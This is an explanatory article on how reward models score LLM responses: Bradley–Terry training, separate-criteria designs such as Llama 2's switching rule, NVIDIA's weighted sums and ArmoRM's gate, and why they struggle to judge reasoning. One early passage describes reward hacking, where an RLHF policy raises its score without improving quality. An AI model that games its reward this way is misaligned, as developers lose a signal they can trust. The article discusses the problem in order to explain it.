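# Multi-objective reward models for scoring LLM responses and their limits on reasoning-heavy judgement

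## Reward models, separate criteria and what makes reasoning hard to judge

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers meant to indicate better responses. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use reward models to train an LLM or choose among its outputs, especially when no program can check the answer, as with the tone of a letter or the usefulness of advice. A multi-objective reward model scores each criterion separately, such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, and a formula then combines the scores into one. People can inspect and adjust the separate scores, but having them may not make it easier to identify a sound proof or a working program.

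Most reward models are built from ordinary LLMs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design, which adds a small output layer, the head, to a language model. The large network underneath, the backbone, turns the prompt and response into internal features, and the head turns the features at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score. The model computes this score in a single pass and, unlike later generative judges, doesn't write out any reasoning.

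Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, list the main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy alone. It draws N responses to a prompt $x$ and keeps the one with the highest score $r$:

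$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Data filtering uses the same generate-and-score procedure, typically with 10 to 30 responses per prompt, but then trains the model further on the highest-scoring ones. A faulty score in best-of-N gives the user one bad answer, but in RLHF it teaches the policy to produce more bad answers of the same kind. The score then rises while quality does not, which researchers call reward hacking.

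### From comparisons to scores

The usual raw material is a comparison. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. To get from picks to scores, most builders use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first response wins:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

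Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

A score gap of 1 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.31, and the same gap in the wrong direction a loss of 1.31, so pairs in the wrong order affect the network's training most.

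The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a shift that can vary from prompt to prompt. A poem that scores 4.2 is not necessarily better of its kind than a geometry proof that scores 3.1. This can cause problems for one of the filtering rules in Lambert's textbook, which keeps the top-scoring responses across all prompts.

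How much the size of the gaps between scores matters depends on how the scores are used. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, asked why a model familiar from matching players in games should work for text, and argued that a reward model only needs to get the order right. That is enough for best-of-N. In RLHF the gaps also matter, because training usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving that penalty. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore train different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues note.

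Pairwise labels also discard information, including how much better one response is than the other. Some datasets start with absolute ratings, where each response gets its own mark, often from 1 to 5. UltraFeedback, a large dataset rated by a language model, has marks for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, as well as an overall score. Developers commonly convert such marks into a winner and a loser. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024), which introduced the ArmoRM model, criticizes this conversion because a pair with marks of 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair with marks of 2 and 3.

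Losing the strength of preference may not matter much. Meta's Llama 2 team restored it in training by subtracting a margin from the score gap, so a response rated 5 had to outscore one rated 2 by more than a response rated 3 did. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains. But both teams were training on a single overall score, so their experience is only weak evidence about ratings on separate criteria.

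Comparisons have a worse problem when used to judge reasoning, because the preferred response may still be wrong. Lambert observes that the annotator picks a response even when all of them are wrong. If two solutions to an equation both end in a wrong value, the label can reflect partial progress, clarity or politeness, but not a correct final answer.

### Why people wanted separate scores

Criteria can conflict. A fuller answer may be less safe, and a friendlier one less accurate. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2% of the comparisons, they preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. That share is modest, but the researchers had favoured prompts that need no specialist knowledge, and ties were common.

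Annotators rated 72.4% of pairs as tied on truthfulness but only 13.8% as tied overall, so in at least 58% of comparisons they picked an overall winner despite seeing no difference in truthfulness. A model trained on such overall verdicts will mostly learn about qualities other than truthfulness.

A single score also hides its reasons. Wang and colleagues imagine a reward model whose high score for some response comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. Nobody looking at the total could tell. With the parts in view, a developer could spot the problem and set the share for length to zero. (The percentages are an illustration, not a measurement.)

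Verbosity bias is the tendency to score longer responses higher regardless of their quality, and both people and models show it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces part of it to human annotators, who preferred longer answers and passed that preference on through their labels. Models can exaggerate the bias. In the PRIMEAPE tests, ten of the twelve LLM judges picked the longer response more often than the human annotators did.

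*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on grade-school maths questions, each with a concise correct answer, a padded version of that answer and an incorrect answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words, and the other two kinds fewer than 190. An unbiased model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model, built on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise and far better when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and lost accuracy when the correct answer was padded, so a short wrong answer could outscore a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

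Penalizing length can make answers worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes, not RLHF itself. The experiment covered only one small policy and one reward model, but it clearly shows that correcting one criterion can worsen another.

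### From several scores back to one

A multi-objective reward model with $k$ criteria returns a vector, an ordered list of numbers:

$$\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k)$$

Scores on separate criteria don't always show which response is better overall. Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, while response B scores 3 and 4. Best-of-N must still keep one of them, and RLHF must still push the policy in some direction, so both need a rule that combines each response's scores into a single number. The winner then depends on the weights. A wins by 3.4 to 3.3 with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on correctness, but B wins by 3.5 to 3.0 with equal weights.

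However, if the model gives a wrong solution and a right one the same correctness score, no weight on correctness will separate them, and their scores on the other criteria will determine which ranks higher. A bad ranking can therefore come from either the combination rule or the correctness score, and the final score alone does not show which.

### Reasoning-heavy judgement

Reasoning-heavy judgement means choosing between responses whose quality depends on whether a chain of reasoning or a program is correct. For example, a prompt might ask for the solution of $3(x - 4) = 2x + 5$.

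The long response has a heading for each step. It explains that the bracket must be expanded first and writes $3x - 4 = 2x + 5$. It collects the terms, gets $x = 9$, then checks that $3 \times 9 - 4 = 23$ and $2 \times 9 + 5 = 23$. The terse response is one line: $3x - 12 = 2x + 5$, so $x = 17$.

The short response is right. The long one multiplied $x$ by 3 but not the 4, and its check used the faulty line instead of the original equation.

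| Cue | Long response | Terse response | What it takes to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | Headed steps | One line | A glance |
| Explanation and tone | Patient, ends with a check | None | A glance |
| Do the lines follow from one another? | Yes, after the first | Yes | Reading the response alone |
| Expansion of the bracket | Wrong | Right | Redoing the step from the prompt |
| Final value | 9, wrong | 17, right | Substituting it into the original equation |

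All but the last two rows of the table favour the long response or are neutral. The last two favour the terse one, and they are the rows that take work to judge. An equation is also an easy case, because anyone can check the answer by substituting it. A proof can't be checked that way, and a program may need to be run on inputs that its author did not think of.

Real test items are similar. One in RewardBench 2 is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response works through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. Three incorrect responses call it obtuse, and one of these includes, within an orderly analysis, the claim that 80° is greater than 90°. Pan and colleagues warn that length bias is especially harmful on such material, because a scorer may reward a longer chain of steps whether or not the steps are valid.

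*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models work through a problem when they judge a solution to it. The models tested should have had the best chance of doing so, because their training labels marked solutions or steps as correct or incorrect rather than merely preferred. Deleting the question from the input changed the scores little, and it changed the ranking of solutions less than deleting the first half of the solution did. In best-of-16 selection across four maths benchmarks, one of the reward models reached an average accuracy of 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single answer with no selection.

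Read without the question, the long response above contains no errors. Its first equation leads correctly to $x = 9$, and the check succeeds. A scorer that attends mainly to whether the lines are consistent with each other would pass it. Still, the result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Solutions often restate the problem, so deleting the question may remove little information, and selection gained only about two points to begin with, so any difference would be hard to detect. The models also used the question when they had it, since replacing its numbers with random ones changed the scores much more than deleting it did. Matching numbers between question and solution is a real but shallow check.

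The standard measure of success on such material is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Guessing yields 50%, but a scorer that always picked the longer response would get every pair like the equation example wrong. Conversely, a test set whose correct answers happened to be longer would have made the DeBERTa model look better at maths than it was. Some benchmarks compare one correct response with three incorrect ones, as most of RewardBench 2 does, so guessing yields 25%. Scores on the two scales are not directly comparable, because a scorer with 90% accuracy on each of three independent comparisons would rank the correct response first in only 73% of such groups.

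Both kinds of accuracy are measured on a fixed set of responses, but a policy trained against the score starts to produce responses unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no measurement on the fixed set can show whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted the optimization pressure to another bias, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

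## Fixed rules for combining separate scores, 2022 to mid-2024

An early reason to score criteria separately was that helpfulness and safety can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb would help the person who asked for them but are unsafe. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic reported that the two goals sometimes trade off. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, cites that finding as a reason to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

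### Llama 2's switching rule

Meta's annotators compared pairs of responses under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and the company collected about 1.4 million comparisons. The two resulting reward models differed much more in accuracy on helpfulness pairs than on safety pairs. On helpfulness pairs where annotators saw a significant difference, the helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. On the equivalent safety pairs, the helpfulness model was right 89.9% of the time and the safety model 94.3%. Meta suggested that tension between the two goals would make it hard for a single model to judge both. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they compare two separate models and do not show how a shared model would have performed.

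Meta turned the two scores into one reward by switching between them. Write $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The combined reward for prompt $x$ and response $y$ is

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta's team had tagged the prompts that seemed likely to draw out unsafe responses. For all other prompts, the threshold of 0.15 served as a backup for catching unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it.

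After the switch, Meta stretched the score with the logit function, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which undoes the squeezing of scores into the range from 0 to 1. It then standardized the results, to keep training stable and in balance with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Some invented scores show how the switch itself behaves:

| Prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward before rescaling |
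|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No tag | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| No tag | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safety tag | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The rule's main strength is that helpfulness cannot raise the reward of a response whose safety score is below the threshold. But around the threshold, a change of 0.02 in the safety score can move the reward from 0.90 to 0.14. In the second and third rows, a response with a failing safety score outranks a safe but useless one, because the rule compares numbers from two different models as if they were on one scale.

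For tagged prompts, the rule does not directly use helpfulness, so it ranks a refusal against a careful, useful answer on safety alone. Meta partly offset this by making helpfulness data 10% of the safety model's training mix, which it found especially beneficial when both responses in a pair were safe.

Neither reward model scored correctness directly, so a wrong solution got a lower reward only if the helpfulness model had learned to score such answers lower. Meta's human evaluation of the finished chat models included no coding or reasoning prompts.

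### An early weighted sum

A month before Llama 2, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) added three scores together. The task was to answer factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers trained one reward model per type of error. The first checked each sub-sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. The second checked each sentence for facts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages. The third scored the completeness of the whole answer.

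The first two models returned +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one. Added up over a response, and leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} R_k(x,y,j)$$

where $L_k$ is the number of segments that model $k$ scores. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. These numbers can mislead. An answer of three sentences, each with two sub-sentences, can earn up to 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for relevance but only 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for accuracy, although accuracy has the larger weight.

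Changing one weight also affected the other criteria. When the researchers raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the other two fixed, the share of sub-sentences that passed the relevance check rose from 42.5% to 63.7%. Answers became less complete and about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that passed the factual check fell from 86.0% to 76.0%. These figures come from the reward models, and the factual one matched human labels only 77.8% of the time. However, a manual check of 30 examples found the same pattern in 24.

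The method gave modest gains over ordinary training on overall preferences. Annotators rated its answers better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The separate criteria seemed easier to learn. The completeness model correctly predicted 70.9% of comparisons on completeness, while a model of overall preference correctly predicted 57.2% of overall comparisons, not far above chance. However, checking a sentence against a passage is much easier than checking a derivation, where no supplied text contains the answer.

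### Ratings on several criteria

General-purpose reward models needed ratings of all kinds of responses. Three public datasets supplied them:

| Dataset | Prompts | Rated responses | Raters | Criteria | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (October 2023) | 63,967 | 255,864 | GPT-4 | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 1 to 5 |
| HelpSteer (November 2023) | 10,459 | 37,120 | About 200 people | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 0 to 4 |
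| HelpSteer2 (June 2024) | 10,681 | 21,362 | About 1,000 people, at least three per response | Same as HelpSteer | 0 to 4 |

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected responses from 17 language models and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate each one on four criteria, with a written rationale for each rating. They trained their reward model, UltraRM, on the plain average of the four ratings, a weighted sum with equal weights. It matched human choices on four test sets 71.0% of the time, against 69.9% for a version trained on GPT-4's single overall score. This small gain may not come from the separate criteria, because GPT-4 could compare four responses to a prompt when it rated the criteria but saw only one at a time when it gave the overall score.

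Cui and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare model outputs. The two broadly agreed on writing and question answering but diverged on coding, mathematics and logic. An expert then worked out the correct answers to the reasoning questions, and the resulting tally of wins, ties and losses closely matched the human one. The set was small, but the result suggests that GPT-4's labels were weakest on reasoning tasks, where a correctness score most needs good labels.

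NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used human ratings. It defined correctness as the inclusion of all pertinent facts without errors, and coherence as consistency and clarity. Complexity measures how much expertise a response took to write, and verbosity how much detail it contains. An example in the later guidelines shows that some ratings can change while another stays the same. When the prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no, the response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 0 for verbosity. A full sentence with the same content gets 3, 4 and 2.

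Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) put far more effort into quality control for the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, and excluded about half of the annotations they collected. They also filtered out prompts containing code, because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge it. HelpSteer2 therefore contains almost no direct evidence about what makes a program correct for reward models to train on.

Both papers report how strongly each attribute's ratings correlate with helpfulness ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. The last column gives agreement between HelpSteer2 annotators, measured by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

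| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Helpfulness and correctness are almost the same rating. In HelpSteer2, they share 89% of their variation (the square of their correlation), and a response's correctness rating can be predicted from its helpfulness rating with a typical error of about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, and adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%.

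The NVIDIA team suggested that once nearly all responses are coherent, factual accuracy decides how helpful they are, which would mean annotators were paying attention to the right thing. But the definitions of helpfulness and correctness also overlap, since annotators were instructed to lower the correctness score for missing details as well as for errors. The same person also gave both ratings, so a general impression of the response could have influenced each one.

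The overlap between helpfulness and correctness ratings limits what two separate heads can learn. A correctness head that repeats the helpfulness score will be nearly right on nearly every training example. It will be clearly wrong only on the few responses whose two ratings differ, such as a useful-looking answer with a serious error. If it doesn't learn from those, raising the weight on correctness just adds weight to helpfulness.

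### Attribute regression and NVIDIA's weights

NVIDIA used HelpSteer2 to train two reward models, one on Meta's Llama 3 70B and one on its own Nemotron-4 340B (the numbers give the parameters in billions). *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the design. A single linear layer reads the backbone's features at the end of the response and returns five numbers, one per attribute. Training makes these predictions $\hat{r}_k$ match the human ratings $r_k$ by minimizing the squared error, averaged over all rated responses:

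$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat{r}_k - r_k)^2$$

Suppose annotators rated a response 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the model predicts 3.5, 3, 4, 2 and 2.5. The squared-error loss is 0.25 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.5, and two thirds of it comes from correctness, the second score.

Unlike Bradley–Terry training, regression ties scores to a fixed scale, so a 4 on one prompt should mean the same as a 4 on another. NVIDIA's researchers also argued that regression helps separate quality from length, because the model must predict verbosity as its own rating. But when the model cannot distinguish correct solutions from similar-looking incorrect ones, regression trains it to give them all an average score. If half the solutions deserve 4 for correctness and half deserve 0, predicting 2 for all of them gives the smallest average error, and the other criteria then determine which solution scores highest.

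NVIDIA recommends multiplying each of the five predictions by a fixed weight and adding the results to get a single reward. The weights come from NVIDIA's model cards for the larger model, *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, and the smaller one, *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*. The last column multiplies the larger model's weight by the standard deviation of the human ratings to show how much each attribute typically moves the total.

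| Attribute | Weight, 340B model | Weight, 70B model | Spread of ratings | 340B weight × spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0.76 | −0.25 |

The minus sign means that verbosity lowers the score. In the previous section's equation example, the long solution was wrong and the one-line solution was right, so a verbosity gap of 4 points would give the right answer an advantage of 1.32. A long, correct proof could lose as much, although the guidelines reduce this risk somewhat by having annotators judge length against what the prompt calls for.

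NVIDIA chose the weights by searching for the values that worked best on RewardBench, the 2,985-pair predecessor of RewardBench 2. This helps explain why the weight on helpfulness could differ so much between two models trained on the same data. When two scores rise and fall together, their total weight affects the ranking far more than how that weight is split between them, so many splits rank responses almost equally well.

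It also means NVIDIA tuned the weights on the same test it then reported. There were only five weights, so the benefit was probably small. The 340B model scored 92.0% overall, the best result at the time, and 93.7% on reasoning, where rivals scored more than 97%. The HelpSteer2 paper calls the good reasoning result unexpected and suggests that learning to judge factual accuracy carried over. In October 2024 a harder benchmark, RM-Bench, cast doubt on that explanation because the model often failed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in mathematics and code.

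The quality of the ratings seems to have mattered more than the regression method. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% overall and 90.7% on reasoning when trained on HelpSteer2 ratings, but 66.1% and 54.9% when trained in the same way on the older HelpSteer ratings.

When NVIDIA used the 70B reward model to train other models, it dropped complexity and verbosity from the formula and kept weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. The benchmark results are therefore for a different reward from the one used in training. Reinforcement learning on this reward lowered a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight. Wang and colleagues suspected that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test. Training directly on pairs labelled by the human helpfulness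 ratings raised the score to 0.632, which they credited to the close link between helpfulness and correctness. The two runs used different algorithms as well as different signals, so they are weak evidence that the learned correctness score caused the drop.

To build training pairs for its 340B chat model, NVIDIA checked responses to mathematics problems with known answers against those answers instead of relying on the reward model. It used the reward model to rank responses to prompts with no objective answer.

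NVIDIA soon stopped using the five-score design as its standard. Its later model *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* combines regression with Bradley–Terry training and returns a single score, which again cannot be compared across prompts.

### The mathematics of the weighted sum

With scores $r_k$ and weights $w_k$, every weighted sum has the form

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

The weights set a fixed trade-off between attributes. In the 340B model, raising correctness by one point adds as much to the combined score as raising complexity by 0.74/0.47 ≈ 1.6 points, whether correctness rises from 0 to 1 or from 3 to 4. The trade-off is also the same for every user. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) drops that assumption and uses HelpSteer2's attributes to define many different preference targets for a model.

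The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. Multiplying a criterion's scores by 4 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 4. If a developer adds a safety score from 0 to 1 to a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, with equal weights, the difference between a dangerous response and a harmless one counts for at most one point of helpfulness. Shifting a scale from 0–4 to 1–5 makes no difference. The spread of the scores also matters. In the 340B model, coherence has more than half the weight of correctness but moves the total only a third as much, because most responses are about equally coherent.

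A sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. For example, two responses might both score 3 for helpfulness, 4 for coherence and 1 for verbosity. The first is plainly written and scores 3 for correctness and 1 for complexity. The second sounds more expert and scores 2 for correctness and 3 for complexity. The 340B weights give totals of 5.10 and 5.30, so the less accurate response ranks higher. If its helpfulness had also dropped by a point, as the correlation suggests it usually would, its total would have been 5.00 and it would have ranked lower. The overlap between the helpfulness and correctness heads therefore gives some protection in ordinary cases, but none when an error doesn't make a response look less helpful.

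Better weights cannot always solve the problem. Suppose that two criteria run from 0 to 10 and three responses are available, scoring (4, 4), (9, 1) and (1, 9). Give the first criterion a weight of $w$ between 0 and 1, and the second the remaining $1-w$. The totals are

$$(4,4) \to 4, \qquad (9,1) \to 1 + 8w, \qquad (1,9) \to 9 - 8w$$

The last two totals always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The balanced response scores 4, so it loses at every value of $w$, even though someone who needs an answer to be at least passable on both counts would choose it.

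When responses are plotted as points on a graph, the straight line from (9, 1) to (1, 9) passes through (5, 5). A weighted sum can never select a point below that line while both ends are available. A balanced response at (6, 6) lies above the line and scores highest whenever $w$ is between 3/8 and 5/8.

In reinforcement learning, averaging scores across responses can also hide imbalance within each response. A model that scores (9, 1) on half its responses and (1, 9) on the other half averages 5 on both criteria, so it earns more than a model that always scores (4, 4).

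Other kinds of rule can choose the balanced response. A threshold that rejects anything below 2 on either criterion leaves only (4, 4). Ranking by lowest score also puts (4, 4) first, because its lowest score is 4 and the others' is 1. Products, minimums and correctness gates became more common in the training methods of 2025 and 2026. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several attributes of a model's responses at once, uses a minimum in evaluation, reporting the smallest improvement on any attribute.

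In mid-2024, however, the main complaint was that the weights stayed the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues, who built ArmoRM, called fixed coefficients too rigid, since safety should count heavily for prompts that could lead to a dangerous answer and much less for mathematics problems. Weights that change with the prompt can meet that objection, but they still cannot select (4, 4), because the proof covers every choice of $w$.

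## Weights set by the prompt: the ArmoRM gate, mid-2024

In ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), a small network called the gating network, or gate, takes in each prompt and computes how much weight each criterion gets. Wang, Xiong and colleagues announced the model in a blog post in May 2024, when it ranked first on RewardBench, and published a paper in June. It has 8 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as NVIDIA's larger reward model.

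The team first trained 19 heads to predict ratings on 19 objectives, then trained the gate to weight the heads. The backbone stayed the same throughout, so training ArmoRM took very little compute. Any improvement over the model that supplied the backbone therefore came from making better use of the same features.

### Nineteen heads on a frozen backbone

The backbone is Llama-3 8B, with parameters from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Wang and colleagues replaced that model's single head and froze everything else. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the backbone produces a vector $f(x,y)$ of 4,096 features at the last token. Each head multiplies the features by its own learned weights $w_i$ and adds up the results (a constant is left out here):

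$$r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot f(x,y)$$

The heads learn by the same squared-error regression as NVIDIA's. Because the backbone is frozen, the task splits into 19 separate linear regressions. If the backbone were also trained, the heads would affect one another through the features they share. Wang and colleagues saved the features in advance and solved the regressions on a CPU.

The ratings came from eight datasets:

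| Dataset | Examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One score |
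| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | One score from a language-model judge |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own; adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following |

The datasets used different scales, so the team rescaled every rating linearly to between 0 and 1 and converted the safe and unsafe labels to 1 and 0. It kept similar objectives separate, such as the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, because the raters and their instructions differed.

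Most ratings in ArmoRM's training data were missing, since a HelpSteer response has only five of the 19 and a BeaverTails response has only one. Training therefore computed the error only on the ratings that existed. Filling the gaps with zeros would have trained the safety head to score every HelpSteer response as unsafe.

Because training skips missing ratings, each head learns only from the kinds of prompts in its own dataset, but it then scores responses to every kind of prompt. For example, the code-style head also scores poems, although its training doesn't determine what those scores mean.

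No objective specifically measures whether a derivation is valid or a program works. The five code objectives mostly measure presentation, although instruction following comes closer to measuring correctness. The 2,400 mathematics examples make up 0.4% of the total and have no separate head.

The closest substitutes for a measure of correct reasoning are HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness. HelpSteer's annotators gave correctness and helpfulness nearly the same ratings, and GPT-4's judgements for UltraFeedback diverged from people's on reasoning tasks. The gate can therefore emphasize correct reasoning only through indirect measures.

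### The gate and the length penalty

The gate takes $f(x)$, the backbone's features at the last token of the prompt, which the backbone already computes when it scores a response. The backbone processes text from left to right, so these features do not depend on the response, and two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights.

The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and ends with 19 raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_{19}$. The softmax function turns them into weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

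$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_{19}}}$$

With only two heads, for instance, raw outputs of 0 and 0.85 would give weights of about 0.3 and 0.7.

Weights that cannot be negative create a problem with length. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, so any mix of them favours long responses. NVIDIA could give verbosity a negative weight, but a softmax gate cannot. ArmoRM instead subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each score before the gate's weights apply:

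$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The team chose each penalty $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the penalty would have a simple formula:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}})}{\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})}$$

This is the slope of the line that best predicts the score from verbosity, so the penalty removes the part of the score that the line accounts for. Wang and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of values and has no such formula, but the idea is the same.

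The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

In an invented example with two weighted heads, helpfulness has a gate weight of 0.3 and correctness has 0.7, and the penalty is 0.5 for both.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Total without penalty | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.695 | 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.245 |
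| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.670 | 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.470 |

The penalty changes the winner from A to B. Any penalty above 0.05 would have done so, because A's lead was small and its verbosity was much higher than B's. B would also have won without any penalty if the gate had given helpfulness a weight below 0.2.

The penalty helps the more correct response in this example, but it would also help a short wrong answer. Suppose two solutions both score 0.70 for helpfulness. One is a correct, full proof that scores 0.80 for correctness and 0.90 for verbosity. The other is wrong, and scores 0.60 for correctness and 0.40 for verbosity. Without the penalty, the proof's overall score is 0.77 and the wrong solution's is 0.63. The penalty lowers these to 0.32 and 0.43, so the wrong solution ranks higher.

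Zero correlation on UltraFeedback does not prevent this on mathematics. Let $b$ be the amount by which a head's score rises, on average, for each unit of verbosity in some set of responses. After the penalty, the slope in that set is

$$b - \lambda_i$$

The penalty makes the slope roughly zero on UltraFeedback as a whole, but $b$ may differ on mathematics problems. If $b$ is 0.2 there and the penalty is 0.5, the adjusted score falls by 0.3 for each unit of verbosity, so the head favours short solutions. If $b$ is 0.8, the head still favours long ones. Even on UltraFeedback, a slope of roughly zero is guaranteed only for each head, not for the final score, because the gate mixes the heads differently for each prompt.

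### How the gate learns its weights

No dataset has labels for how much each objective should count for a given prompt, so the gate learns from comparisons between responses. Wang and colleagues used about a million pairs from ten preference datasets, including 340,000 from UltraFeedback, 157,000 from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 80,000 from PRM-Phase-2, a set of mathematics solutions. They trained the gate by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, with each score gap multiplied by a scaling factor.

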